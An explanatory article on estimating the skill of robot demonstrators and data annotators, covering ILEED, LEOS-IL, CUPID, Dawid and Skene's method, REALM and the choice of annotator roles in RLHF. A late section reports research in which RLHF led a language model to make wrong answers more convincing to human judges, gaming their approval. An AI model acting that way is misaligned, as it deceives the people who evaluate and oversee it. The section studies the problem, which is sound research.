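Robot arms can move in a continuous range of ways, so ILEED models an operator's movements as scattered around the best ones. An expertise of 1 gives the same scatter as the best policy, and 0.25 gives four times the variance, or twice the typical distance from the best movement.

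Unlike a Boltzmann operator, Tom is as likely to drop the nut on the floor as to nudge it slightly off centre. ILEED has no reward function, so it can't rank one mistake as worse than the other.

### Learning the policy and the expertise together

ILEED is given neither the best policy nor the operators' expertise. It adjusts the policy, the situation vectors and the operator vectors together to make all the recorded actions as probable as possible. Operators whose actions fit the current policy receive higher expertise estimates, and the policy moves further towards the actions of operators with high estimates.

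The formula shows how strongly each action counts. Suppose that the current policy gives an action a probability of 0.7 and that Maria takes it. The chance that she took it by following the policy, and not at random, is

0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2/4) = 0.92

If Tom takes the same action, the chance is 0.41. Maria's recording therefore pulls the policy towards this action more than twice as strongly as Tom's does. If ILEED set everyone's expertise to 1, all actions would count fully and the method would be ordinary cloning.

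So ILEED infers skill from agreement, as Lee and Steyvers did with students who put holidays in order. It needs several operators because we can't separate skill from policy using one person's choices. If Maria takes an action 85% of the time, she may have an expertise of 0.8 and a best policy that always takes it, or an expertise of 1 and a best policy that takes it 85% of the time.

Adding Tom's choices rules out some explanations but doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If the best policy takes the action 85% of the time, an expertise of 1 for Maria and 0.25 for Tom fits their choices exactly. In a single situation, ILEED can infer that Maria has four times Tom's expertise, but not how good either of them is. Even this comparison requires both operators to have acted in the same situations, so it would be impossible if Maria recorded only gripping and Tom only aligning.

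### When ILEED recovers the best policy

Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can remove the ambiguity if the situations overlap in the skills they require. The proof assumes that the situation vectors are already known. Suppose that one situation takes gripping, another takes aligning and a third takes both, so that its vector is the sum of the other two. The formula for expertise then implies that an operator's odds in the third situation, ρ/(1 − ρ), are the product of their odds in the other two. Three operators might have these levels:

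| Operator | Gripping | Aligning | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

Another possible explanation is that everyone is slightly better than this and the best policy is slightly more random. That fits the data only if all three operators' expertise rises by the same percentage within each situation. Suppose expertise at gripping and at aligning each rises by about 3%. A's levels become 0.825 and 0.515, and multiplying the odds gives 0.83 for doing both at once, about 4% above the original 0.80. B's level for doing both also rises by about 4%, so data from A and B alone would not rule out this explanation. C's choices do rule it out, because C's new levels give 0.957 for doing both at once, and a 4% increase would require 0.98.

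In general, ILEED recovers the best policy if no such set of percentages works for every operator. Each additional operator makes such a set less likely to exist. If the situations had nothing in common, ILEED could adjust the expertise in each one separately, and the rival explanation would always fit.

The guarantee doesn't cover how ILEED learns the situation vectors, which it does partly by predicting which situation will follow each action. The guarantee is also limited in most of Beliaev and colleagues' experiments, which used a simpler version with one expertise level per operator for all situations. In that version, raising everyone's expertise by the same percentage fits the data equally well, so the data can be used only to compare operators with each other.

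The ambiguity matters less than it might seem, because random errors of this kind never change which action is most common. With enough recordings of every situation, a plain vote would find the best action, as in chess. But robots rarely face exactly the same situation twice, so knowing which operators to trust reduces the number of recordings needed.

### How much ILEED helps

Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, with gains averaging 7% and reaching 60%. In their detailed results, ILEED beat the best competitor in 13 settings, tied with it in eight and did worse in two.

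Sixteen of the settings are grid worlds, simple games in which an agent walks to a goal past obstacles or lava, or has to unlock a door. The demonstrators were simulated and followed ILEED's noise model exactly. In the game with obstacles, when only one demonstrator in ten was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 out of about 1 and plain cloning scored 0.18. Estimating expertise can't explain all of this advantage, because ILEED still scored 0.94 and cloning 0.63 when all ten demonstrators were equally competent and there was no difference in expertise to find. Some of the advantage may come from treating the few random actions in the data as noise. In the game with the locked door, with one competent demonstrator in ten, ILEED scored 0.57, while GAIL, an imitation method that can practise in the game, scored 0.96.

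A separate experiment tested expertise that varies by situation. An agent had to play three games in a row, and each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one game and almost random at the other two. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. When limited to a single expertise level per demonstrator, ILEED scored 0.19. When all three demonstrators were good at everything, ILEED scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator 0.94, so estimating expertise did not help.

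The other seven settings use the human demonstrations of Square. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot succeeded.

| Demonstrations | Number | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse operators | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Okay operators | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Better operators | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
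| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Single expert | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | not tested |

ILEED gains 7 to 8 points over cloning with memory when both operators have the same grade, 3 to 4 points when the grades differ, and nothing when all six operators contribute. If the gains came from telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, they should grow as the operators become more varied. This pattern isn't conclusive, because two operators with the same grade may still differ and each figure is an average of only three runs. But the robot results are only weak evidence that estimating people's expertise helps.

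These results are better evidence against discarding the weaker operators. ILEED reaches 72.7% with only the better operators' demonstrations and 78.0% with everyone's. Cloning with memory gains 12 points from the extra 200 demonstrations, without any information about who recorded them. Weaker operators' demonstrations may help because they show the operators getting into awkward positions and recovering, which a robot also has to do. Still, 200 demonstrations by one expert produced better results than 300 by the mixed group.

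Beliaev and colleagues also tested ILEED on chess endgames with only kings and pawns, from games between players rated 1000 to 2000. They divided the players into five groups by rating and treated each group as one demonstrator, without giving ILEED the ratings. From the weakest group to the strongest, it estimated expertise levels of 0.921, 0.927, 0.930, 0.9328 and 0.9329. This order is correct, and a random ordering would be correct one time in 120, although the top two groups are nearly tied.

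ILEED's policy played poorly, losing 3.3 pawns per move on average, compared with 4.0 for cloning and 12.3 for random moves. The expertise levels of over 0.92 measure how closely each group of players followed this poor policy, not how close they came to perfect play. ILEED ranked the players correctly even though it hadn't learned to play well.

### Shared habits and bad actions

ILEED models lack of skill only as randomness. Suppose that six of ten operators always push the nut down before it is aligned, and the other four always align it first. ILEED can treat pushing as the best action, give the six an expertise of nearly 1 and treat the four as guessers. Or it can treat aligning as best and the six as guessers. A guesser would choose each of these actions one time in four, so one choice from each operator favours the first explanation by 4⁶ to 4⁴, or 16 to 1. After ten choices each,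 the odds are about a trillion to one. Unless the four show their skill in other situations, the robot copies the bad habit and ILEED rates the best operators lowest.

The same failure occurs in chess, where a vote among weak players selects the blunders they share. It also affects an operator with an unusual but good strategy, because a model built around everyone else's movements treats that operator's movements as noise.

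ILEED also can't represent an operator who is worse than random. In the model, an operator with the lowest possible expertise still chooses the best of four actions 25% of the time. If a real operator chooses it only 5% of the time, ILEED can at most ignore them, even though their choices help show which action is best. A Boltzmann model with a negative β could use those choices.

Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that one number per situation is a simple account of skill, and they suggest modelling kinds of error other than noise.

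### Separating two kinds of behaviour with one question

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, replace random errors with a second policy. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same good behaviour with the same bad behaviour, in different proportions:

data from demonstrator i = α_i × good behaviour + (1 − α_i) × bad behaviour

The expertise level α_i is the share of the demonstrator's actions that are good. Under this definition, a mistake such as pushing the nut too early can be a habit, so the most common action isn't necessarily the right one.

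Their method, LEOS-IL, begins by training a network to predict who recorded each action. Suppose that Maria and Tom recorded the same number of actions, and that 90% of Maria's and 10% of Tom's are good. Then 90% of the good actions are Maria's, and 90% of the bad ones are Tom's. The higher the probability the network gives that an action is Maria's, the more likely the action is to be good. A formula can turn these probabilities into a score for every action, but it requires the α values, which are unknown. LEOS-IL therefore starts with random α values, scores the actions, sets each α to the share of that person's actions that score above one half, and repeats. If everyone ends up with nearly the same α, the method has failed to separate the two behaviours, so it starts again.

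We can't tell from the data which behaviour is the good one. If we swap the two names and replace every α by 1 − α, we get the same data, with Tom as the expert. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about opposite goals predicts this sort of ambiguity. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking a person whether the labels of five actions are right, and they reverse all the labels if most of the five are wrong. They found that one question worked about as well as five, but asking more questions is an easy precaution when the separation is less clean. In their hardest test, 86% of the labels were correct, so asking about one randomly chosen action would lead them to reverse the labels wrongly about 14% of the time, and asking about five would do so about 2% of the time.

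Even a vague comparison would be enough to settle which behaviour is good. Suppose somebody knows only that Maria is better than Tom, not by how much or at what. Subtracting Tom's data from Maria's gives

(α_Maria − α_Tom) × (good behaviour − bad behaviour)

Since Maria's data has the larger share of good behaviour (α_Maria), any action that is more common in her data than in the other operator's must be more typical of good behaviour than of bad. This comparison doesn't determine how much of anyone's data is good, so the learner needs further assumptions. Pan and colleagues assume that some actions are almost certainly good and others almost certainly bad. They also describe earlier methods that need more human input. L2D uses quality labels on a small part of the data, and PAIL learns a reward from people's pairwise preferences.

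After scoring the demonstrations, LEOS-IL lets the robot practise with the scores as its reward, and keeps correcting them. In tests with simulated walking and swimming bodies, it estimated the expertise of six demonstrators, whose true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, with an average error below 0.004. On a four-legged body called Ant, the data came from a good policy that earned a reward of about 6,800 and a bad one that earned about 1,300. LEOS-IL earned about 6,100, while ILEED earned 1,400 and cloning 1,300.

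When all the demonstrators were poor, with skill levels from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL overestimated their skill, placing it between 0.15 and 0.25 on Ant. Only 43% to 79% of the actions it labelled as good were good, depending on the robot's body. Corrections during practice raised this to between 88% and nearly 100%, and the Ant robot still scored about 5,900.

These results don't show that LEOS-IL would do as well with real operators. The demonstrators were simulated and shared one bad policy, as the method assumes. Unlike ILEED, LEOS-IL could practise. The researchers also gave LEOS-IL the share of the data that was good, which set how many actions it kept during practice. An error in that share can greatly reduce the reward. On Ant, when 10% of the data was good and the method kept 20%, its reward fell from about 5,900 to 1,800.

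The central assumption could also fail in a way that a few questions wouldn't reveal. LEOS-IL divides the data by whatever distinguishes the demonstrators. If the clearest difference between Maria and Tom is that one works from the left and the other from the right, it may divide the data by side. The person answering the questions would then be judging two styles, and the robot would learn to avoid one of them for no reason. A bad habit that all the operators share to the same degree would also go undetected, because it doesn't help predict who recorded an action.

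### Valuing a demonstration by its effect on the robot

Another approach measures how each demonstration affects the trained robot, without estimating the operator's skill. One could retrain the robot without each demonstration in turn and compare the results, but this would take hundreds of training runs. An *influence function* estimates the effect from a single run by calculating how a slight change in the weight of one demonstration would change the trained robot.

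Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply this to the robot's success. They train a robot on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task 25 to 100 times, and record which attempts succeed. For each demonstration they then calculate

value = average over attempts of R × (influence on the robot's actions in that attempt)

R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The influence is positive if the demonstration made the robot's actions more probable. Suppose a demonstration has an influence of 0.3 in each of 15 successful attempts and 0.5 in each of 10 failures. Its value is (15 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.5)/25, or −0.02, so the robot would probably do slightly better without it. The researchers remove the demonstrations with the lowest values, or choose the ones with the highest values from a new batch.

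Robomimic includes grades for its operators, which allows a direct comparison between scoring demonstrations and rating people. One method, DemInf, scores demonstrations by how varied and predictable they are, without needing the robot to attempt the task. When filtering the data, DemInf kept the demonstrations with the highest grades, but robots trained on CUPID's choices did as well or better. A version of CUPID that also penalises noisy demonstrations produced the best robots. In three of five comparisons, it beat selecting demonstrations directly by the operators' grades.

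The benefit of training on fewer demonstrations depended on the task. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the robot worse, which is consistent with ILEED performing only as well as cloning when all six operators contributed. For lifting a cube, about 15% of the data was enough. For Transport, in which two arms pass a hammer from one to the other, training on less than a third of the demonstrations produced a better robot than training on all of them.

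CUPID's advantage is clearest in two experiments with a real robot arm in which poor skill wasn't the problem. In one, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and one third picked it up. The researchers then shifted the weight in the bin so that sliding no longer worked, and the robot, which had learned to slide, failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after filtering, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of 25 trials. DemInf gave the more varied pick-up demonstrations a lower quality score, and the robot trained on its selection kept sliding. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because CUPID used the robot's failures with the altered bin, while DemInf used only the original demonstrations.

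In the other experiment, the robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally or, if another book lay on top, vertically. Most of the horizontal demonstrations happened to have a white background. The robot learned to pull horizontally whenever it saw white and succeeded in 44% of trials. CUPID removed demonstrations that strengthened this link, which raised success to 84%. Every operator had done the task correctly, so rating the operators could not have exposed the problem.

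CUPID needs a robot that can safely fail dozens of times. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a small set of good demonstrations instead. They score each step of a demonstration by how closely its effect on the trained robot matches that of the most similar good step. They then average the scores over the whole demonstration, because selecting single steps kept too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching. They report improvements of up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on real robots over methods that select demonstrations by their resemblance to good ones. In one test, however, they kept as many demonstrations as had succeeded, a number that someone sorting unlabelled data wouldn't know.

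*Attribution by influence* also has to work for robots that learn many tasks at once. *ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's approach to a multi-task model that follows instructions in words and acts on camera images. Agia and colleagues had already found that demonstrations chosen with a small single-task model also improved a large general-purpose one. The large model's earlier training hadn't taught it to ignore poor demonstrations, so somebody still had to remove them.

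### When to rate demonstrations instead of people

Rating operators works best when skill is a stable trait. Fifty demonstrations by one person contain thousands of movements, so even a weak signal of skill in each movement adds up. The learner needs to know only who recorded each demonstration, and it can apply an operator's rating to their next recording. It doesn't need a trained robot or any attempts at the task.

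Ratings of people become less useful when the same person's work varies. On Square, the three grades account for only about a third of the variance in how long demonstrations took. The rest comes from differences between the two operators in each grade, between one person's attempts, and between starting positions. If the lengths followed bell curves, a demonstration by a worse operator would be shorter than one by a better operator about one time in seven.

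Robomimic includes an extreme case called Can-Paired. One experienced operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions. In one, the operator puts the can in the correct bin, and in the other, the operator throws it out of the robot's reach. Assigning this operator a single expertise level means treating both kinds of demonstration alike. Cloning with memory succeeded in only 70.0% of trials on this dataset. Lee and colleagues tested their demonstration scores on the same data, using ten successful recordings as examples of good behaviour.

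Rating demonstrations is also better when the problem is the mix of demonstrations, as with the recycling bin and the book. A demonstration's value depends on what else is in the data. A skilled operator's hundredth identical recording may add nothing, while a clumsy recording may be the only example of how to recover from a slip. These values therefore shouldn't be used to measure skill or to decide which operators to keep.

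These methods also need a standard for what counts as good. CUPID takes it from a record of success, and Lee and colleagues take it from chosen examples. If the record covers only whether the nut ended up on the rod, a demonstration that scrapes the arm along the table can get a high value, and the robot will learn to scrape the table too.

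## Rating the people whose judgements train language models

A researcher can check a robot demonstration by whether the nut ends up on the rod. Many of the judgements that train language models can't be checked this way. An annotator may have to say which of two summaries is fairer, or whether a comment is a personal attack, and the developer pays for the judgement because nobody has the answer yet. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* describes this as normal for experts. Their fields seldom have a standard to check them against, and "that's why experts are needed in the first place".

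### Guessing the answers and the error rates in turn

The standard method comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, even when nobody knows the patient's true condition. Its model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often they give each label for each true answer. For toxic comments, an annotator's row might be 70% "toxic", 25% "neutral" and 5% "healthy".

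With the true answers, we could fill in these tables by counting. With the tables, we could calculate how probable each answer is. We have neither, so the method starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps:

P(the answer to item i is k) ∝ π_k × Π θ_m(k, label that annotator m gave to i)

θ_m(k, j) = (expected number of items with answer k that m labelled j) / (expected number of items with answer k that m labelled)

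θ_m(k, j) is the probability that annotator m gives label j when the answer is k, and the product Π runs over the annotators. π_k is the share of items whose answer is k. The second step also updates π_k. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

The simplest version is the "one-coin" model that *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes, in which each annotator has one probability of being right, whatever the answer is. Suppose A and B are equally common answers. One annotator who is right 90% of the time says A, and two who are right 60% of the time say B. Then

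odds for A = (0.9 / 0.1) / (0.6 / 0.4)² = 9 / 2.25 = 4

The majority says B, but A is four times as likely. Six of the weaker annotators would have to say B to outweigh the better one.

The method, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure", has to estimate the 90% and 60% accuracies from the labels alone. Suppose these three people label thousands of items and make their errors independently. The better annotator matches the majority vote 82% of the time and the others match it 76% of the time, because each of them helps to decide the vote. If we take these figures as their accuracies, the two weaker annotators together still outweigh the better one. Each round then lowers the estimate for the weaker two, and at the seventh guess at the answers the better annotator's vote outweighs theirs. The estimates eventually settle at 90% and 60%.

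There is a shortcut that shows where the information comes from. Let c be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who never errs. For any two annotators who err independently on two-way questions,

2 × (share of items on which they agree) − 1 = c₁ × c₂

In the example, the better annotator agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The three products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The better annotator's c is √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8, so their accuracy is 90%. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) builds a general method on comparisons between pairs of annotators.

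Reversing the sign of every c leaves all the products unchanged, so the agreement rates fit equally well if all three people are usually wrong. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) presents software that handles this with a weak prior assumption, worth about eight observations, that annotators are right 60% of the time. The assumption also prevents error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which the original procedure tended to produce.

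The method depends more than it seems to on the assumption that annotators' errors are independent. Suppose one of the two weaker annotators copies the other. They now agree on every item, so their product is 1 instead of 0.04. The same calculation then gives them an accuracy of 100% and gives the better annotator 58%. The method can't detect the copying, because it produces the same agreement as two annotators who are always right.

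Language models used as annotators may well share errors, since they learn from much the same text. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to labels from two such models. The study started the procedure from 400 examples that people had labelled. These help to decide between the models where they differ, since two conflicting labels alone don't show which is right. However, the procedure will usually accept a mistake that both models make.

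The models also differ in how much they try to learn about each person. With seven possible labels, a full confusion matrix has 42 free numbers per annotator, which is too many for a small dataset. The method called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends for language models used as annotators, instead gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness b:

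P(the annotator is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · b))

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.1. Without a measure of easiness, an annotator who happened to receive the hard items would look unskilled.

### Grading one judge alone

Agreement between judges can't be used to rate a judge who grades alone. Weiss and Shanteau's index can, provided the judge grades each item more than once. It divides how much the judge's grades differ between items by how much they vary on the same item.

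The index measures both as mean squares, the measure of variation used in the analysis of variance. Suppose a judge grades three answers twice each on a ten-point scale, and gives them 9 and 8, 6 and 5, and 2 and 3. The mean square between answers is 18 and the mean square within them is 0.5, so the index is 36. A careless judge who gives 9 and 5, 6 and 4, and 2 and 6 gets an index of 0.8.

Suppose a third judge gives 2 and 3 to the first answer, 5 and 6 to the second, and 9 and 8 to the last. This judge has the order backwards but also scores 36. An annotator who simply rewarded longer answers would do just as well, since length is easy to judge the same way twice.

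*Empirical assessment of expertise* reports two studies in which the index distinguished experts from non-experts, but the index doesn't always do so. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins describe a study in which qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly and were unrelated to flying experience.

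Waters and Gobet point out in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* that people who practise with inaccurate feedback learn false relationships and then apply them consistently. An annotator whose only feedback is whether the client accepted the work might learn the client's mistakes. A high index is therefore a poor reason to trust someone's work, though a low one is still a good reason to look at it.

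### Learning expertise while training the model

With Dawid and Skene's method, a developer first estimates the correct answers and then trains a model on them. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do both at once. They take the formula that ILEED uses for robot operators, replace the best policy with a language model, and give each annotator a single expertise level between 0 and 1. They assume that the annotator follows the model's predictions with that probability and otherwise guesses among the K possible labels. As an annotator's level falls towards 0, their labels stop affecting the model.

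Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, this one works when only one person labels each question, because the model links questions by their content. It assigns a higher expertise level to people whose labels it can predict from the pattern in everyone's labels than to people whose labels it can't.

Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, a family of small language models, on labels from real crowd workers. In one dataset, workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia were personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a set of trusted labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, REALM reached an accuracy of 92.4% and ordinary fine-tuning 84.7%. With all the labels, the results for the 250-million-parameter model were:

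| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 84.9% |
| Dawid and Skene's answers | 91.6% |
| All labels, with REALM | 93.5% |
| Trusted labels | 96.3% |

Most of REALM's gain over the majority vote comes from estimating reliability at all, and a smaller part comes from estimating it during training. Leaving out the middling workers makes the gain look larger than it would be in an ordinary crowd. REALM made almost no difference on emotion labels for Reddit comments, where the annotators were trained raters of similar quality.

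Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the expertise estimates by simulating annotators with known accuracies. In pools of five and ten annotators, the rank correlation between true accuracy and estimated expertise was between 0.82 and 1.00. The estimated values were less accurate than the ranking. The table shows the estimates for three annotators who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The last column, which the researchers don't report, gives the values that would fit their formula if the model got every answer right.

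| Dataset | Options per question | Estimated expertise | Values that fit the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 4 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.21 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.82, 0.33, 0.02 | 0.87, 0.33, 0 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.89, 0.39, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.38, 0 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.99, 0.82, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.25, 0 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.00 | 0.80, 0, 0 |

Ghiasvand and colleagues warn that the estimates are too low for unreliable annotators, but explain that training requires only a ranking of annotators by reliability. Part of the underestimate comes from how expertise is defined. They interpret it as the probability of a correct label, but in their formula a guesser with an expertise of 0 is still right one time in K on questions with K options. Someone who is right 10% of the time on four-way questions does worse than a guesser but can't score below 0. The estimates for OpenBookQA and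 RiddleSense are nearly exact when measured against the formula.

The expertise estimates are inaccurate on two-way questions. On PIQA, a set of everyday physics questions, an annotator who was right 90% of the time got an expertise of 0.30, and 0.28 when both of the other annotators were right only 10% of the time. As with ILEED, a higher expertise and a less confident model can fit the same labels, and the researchers find this hardest to resolve when there are only two options. The estimates still put the annotators in the correct order and the trained model still did well, so the estimates are usable for ranking. But annotators in RLHF also mostly answer two-way questions, since they are usually asked which of two answers is better.

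REALM works better than Dawid and Skene's method when most annotators are unreliable. In one simulation, three annotators answered every question in OpenBookQA, and two were right only 10% of the time. The model trained on the answers inferred by Dawid and Skene's method scored 19.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while REALM scored 56.6%. The unreliable majority had pulled the older method towards a false consensus. REALM is probably less affected because its language model already contains some knowledge of the world, which makes correct answers easier to predict than arbitrary ones. That advantage should shrink on subjects where the model contains little knowledge or makes the same errors as the majority.

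### Choosing whom to ask

A developer who has estimated people's expertise can use the estimates to decide whom to ask next. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) assumes that Boltzmann-rational "teachers" compare pairs of items, and that each teacher has a different β, which the learner knows in advance. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), Freedman and co-authors don't assume the learner knows β, and they give a procedure for estimating it. They also let teachers charge different prices.

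They call the learner's task a *hidden utility bandit*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Here the learner doesn't see the payoff even after choosing, so at each step it must either pick an option or pay a teacher for information about which outcomes are better. They apply the method to a problem in vaccine testing.

On a two-way question, an annotator with accuracy p provides an average of (2p − 1) · ln(p / (1 − p)) units of evidence per answer. This is 1.76 for an accuracy of 90% and 0.08 for 60%, so the more accurate annotator is worth up to about 22 times the price per answer.

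The most accurate teacher isn't always the most informative. Suppose a learner knows that A is better than B and needs to find out whether it is better by 1 unit or by 3. A teacher who never errs picks A in both cases, so her answers can't help the learner tell them apart. A teacher with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a few dozen of her answers would usually be enough to show which case is true. This works only if the learner already knows her β and her errors do become rarer as the stakes grow.

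### When disagreement is not a lack of skill

All the methods that compare annotators give lower ratings to people who depart from the pattern the others set. Ghiasvand and colleagues state that they want to recover a correct label, and that other researchers want to preserve disagreement. A question such as whether a joke is offensive may have no correct label.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers need to decide what annotators are for, and distinguishes three roles. In *extension*, annotators apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time for, and the developer can overrule them freely. In *evidence*, they know something the developer doesn't, either a fact or what some community believes. In *authority*, they have a right to decide because they represent the people the model will affect. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such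 right, but a group might if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

The role determines whether an expertise weight makes sense. The examples below are Coyne's:

| Role | Example | What disagreement may mean | Should skill affect the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model's tone be excited or neutral? | Somebody misread the developer | Yes, measured by agreement with the developer |
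| Evidence about a fact | Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Somebody is wrong | Yes, measured by accuracy |
| Evidence about a community | Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | The community is divided | Only if annotators are predicting other people's views |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on who won a disputed election? | The representatives disagree | No |

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022, fits the first row. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the workers as a source of evidence.

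A filter like OpenAI's is reasonable for extension but can exclude a minority when the annotators are supposed to represent a community. Suppose ten annotators judge whether comments are offensive, and three of them belong to a group that a fifth of the comments are about. The other seven match the consensus 90% of the time. The three match it equally often on other comments but only 10% of the time on comments about their group, so their overall rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

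The one-coin model weights each vote by the logarithm of the annotator's odds of being right, which is 2.20 for each of the seven and 1.05 for each of the three. When the three call a comment about their group offensive and the seven don't, the three have 17% of the total weight instead of 30%. The model's output doesn't show even that 17%, only odds of about 200,000 to 1 that the comment is inoffensive. If the developers share the majority's view, a filter that requires 75% agreement with them would remove the three altogether.

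Estimating expertise separately for each topic makes things worse here, although it usually helps. The three would have an estimated accuracy of 10% on comments about their own group. The one-coin model would therefore treat them as reliably wrong, and whenever one of them called a comment offensive, it would count that as evidence that the comment wasn't.

The labels alone can't show whether the three annotators should be discounted. They agree with one another, differ from the rest on only one subject, and would probably give the same answers next week, which is some evidence that they aren't being careless. But three annotators who had all read the same false claim about a medicine would show the same pattern. We would want to discount their labels about the medicine but keep the labels about the comments, because of the kind of question each group was answering.

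Coyne decides what role annotators should play by asking what would make an answer to the question correct. If the standard holds whatever anyone believes, as with a medical dose, annotators should supply evidence about a fact. If a community's views make up the standard, as with offensiveness, they should show what those views are, and the reward model should receive the share of people who object instead of a yes or no. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and nothing settles the matter, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate.

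People will disagree about which kind of question they face. Someone who believes in moral facts may want the best moral judges to count for more, while someone who doesn't will want a representative panel. Qualities such as harmlessness also mix several kinds of question, so Coyne recommends collecting judgements about each part separately. He accepts that this takes more computing and leaves open how to weigh the parts against each other.

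Annotators who are confused about their role can appear to lack skill. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whose idea of harmlessness to apply. Of two equally careful annotators, one might follow company policy and the other her own conscience. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. A program that rates annotators by agreement would give one of these two a lower rating because the instructions were unclear.

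One advantage of extension is that the developer stays responsible for the result. Coyne warns against claiming that the public's representatives made a decision when the developer chose them for agreeing with it. A truly representative panel can still outvote the three annotators in the example, but the three would keep their full votes, and the panel would outvote them by a rule that people can know and dispute.

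### Annotators who know less than the model

Annotators may be unable to recognise a right answer even when there is one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge either computer programs or answers to questions about long texts. RLHF made the model's output more convincing to these people but no more often correct. The researchers reported that the rate at which people approved wrong output rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

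Researchers who reviewed the experiment's code in 2025 reported bugs that made the training unrealistic, and when they corrected one of the tests they did not find the effect. It is therefore uncertain how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. But if annotators approve every correct answer and also every wrong answer with a certain kind of polish, a model that learns to write those wrong answers gets the maximum reward. Comparing the annotators with each other wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all approve the same wrong answers.

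Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a model can do better than the weaker judges who train it. They replaced the people with a small language model, about as capable as GPT-2, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on its labels. Their measure was

share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the student achieves when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

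On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half, because it already had the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly served to identify the task. It recovered nearly 80% when it was trained to keep its confident answers even where they differed from the supervisor's. It recovered far less when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is what a reward model does in RLHF. The researchers also warned that a strong student might learn to reproduce its supervisor's errors. Human errors may be especially easy to reproduce, since models are trained on text that contains so many of them.

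The REALM experiments of 2026 contain a clear case of this, although their subject was unreliable annotators. In the simulation with PIQA, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two were wrong 90% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were correct. These are the results of ordinary fine-tuning and of REALM:

| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
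| 80 million parameters | 51.1% | 52.1% | 52.9% |
| 250 million | 46.3% | 65.7% | 67.7% |
| 780 million | 26.3% | 76.5% | 77.8% |

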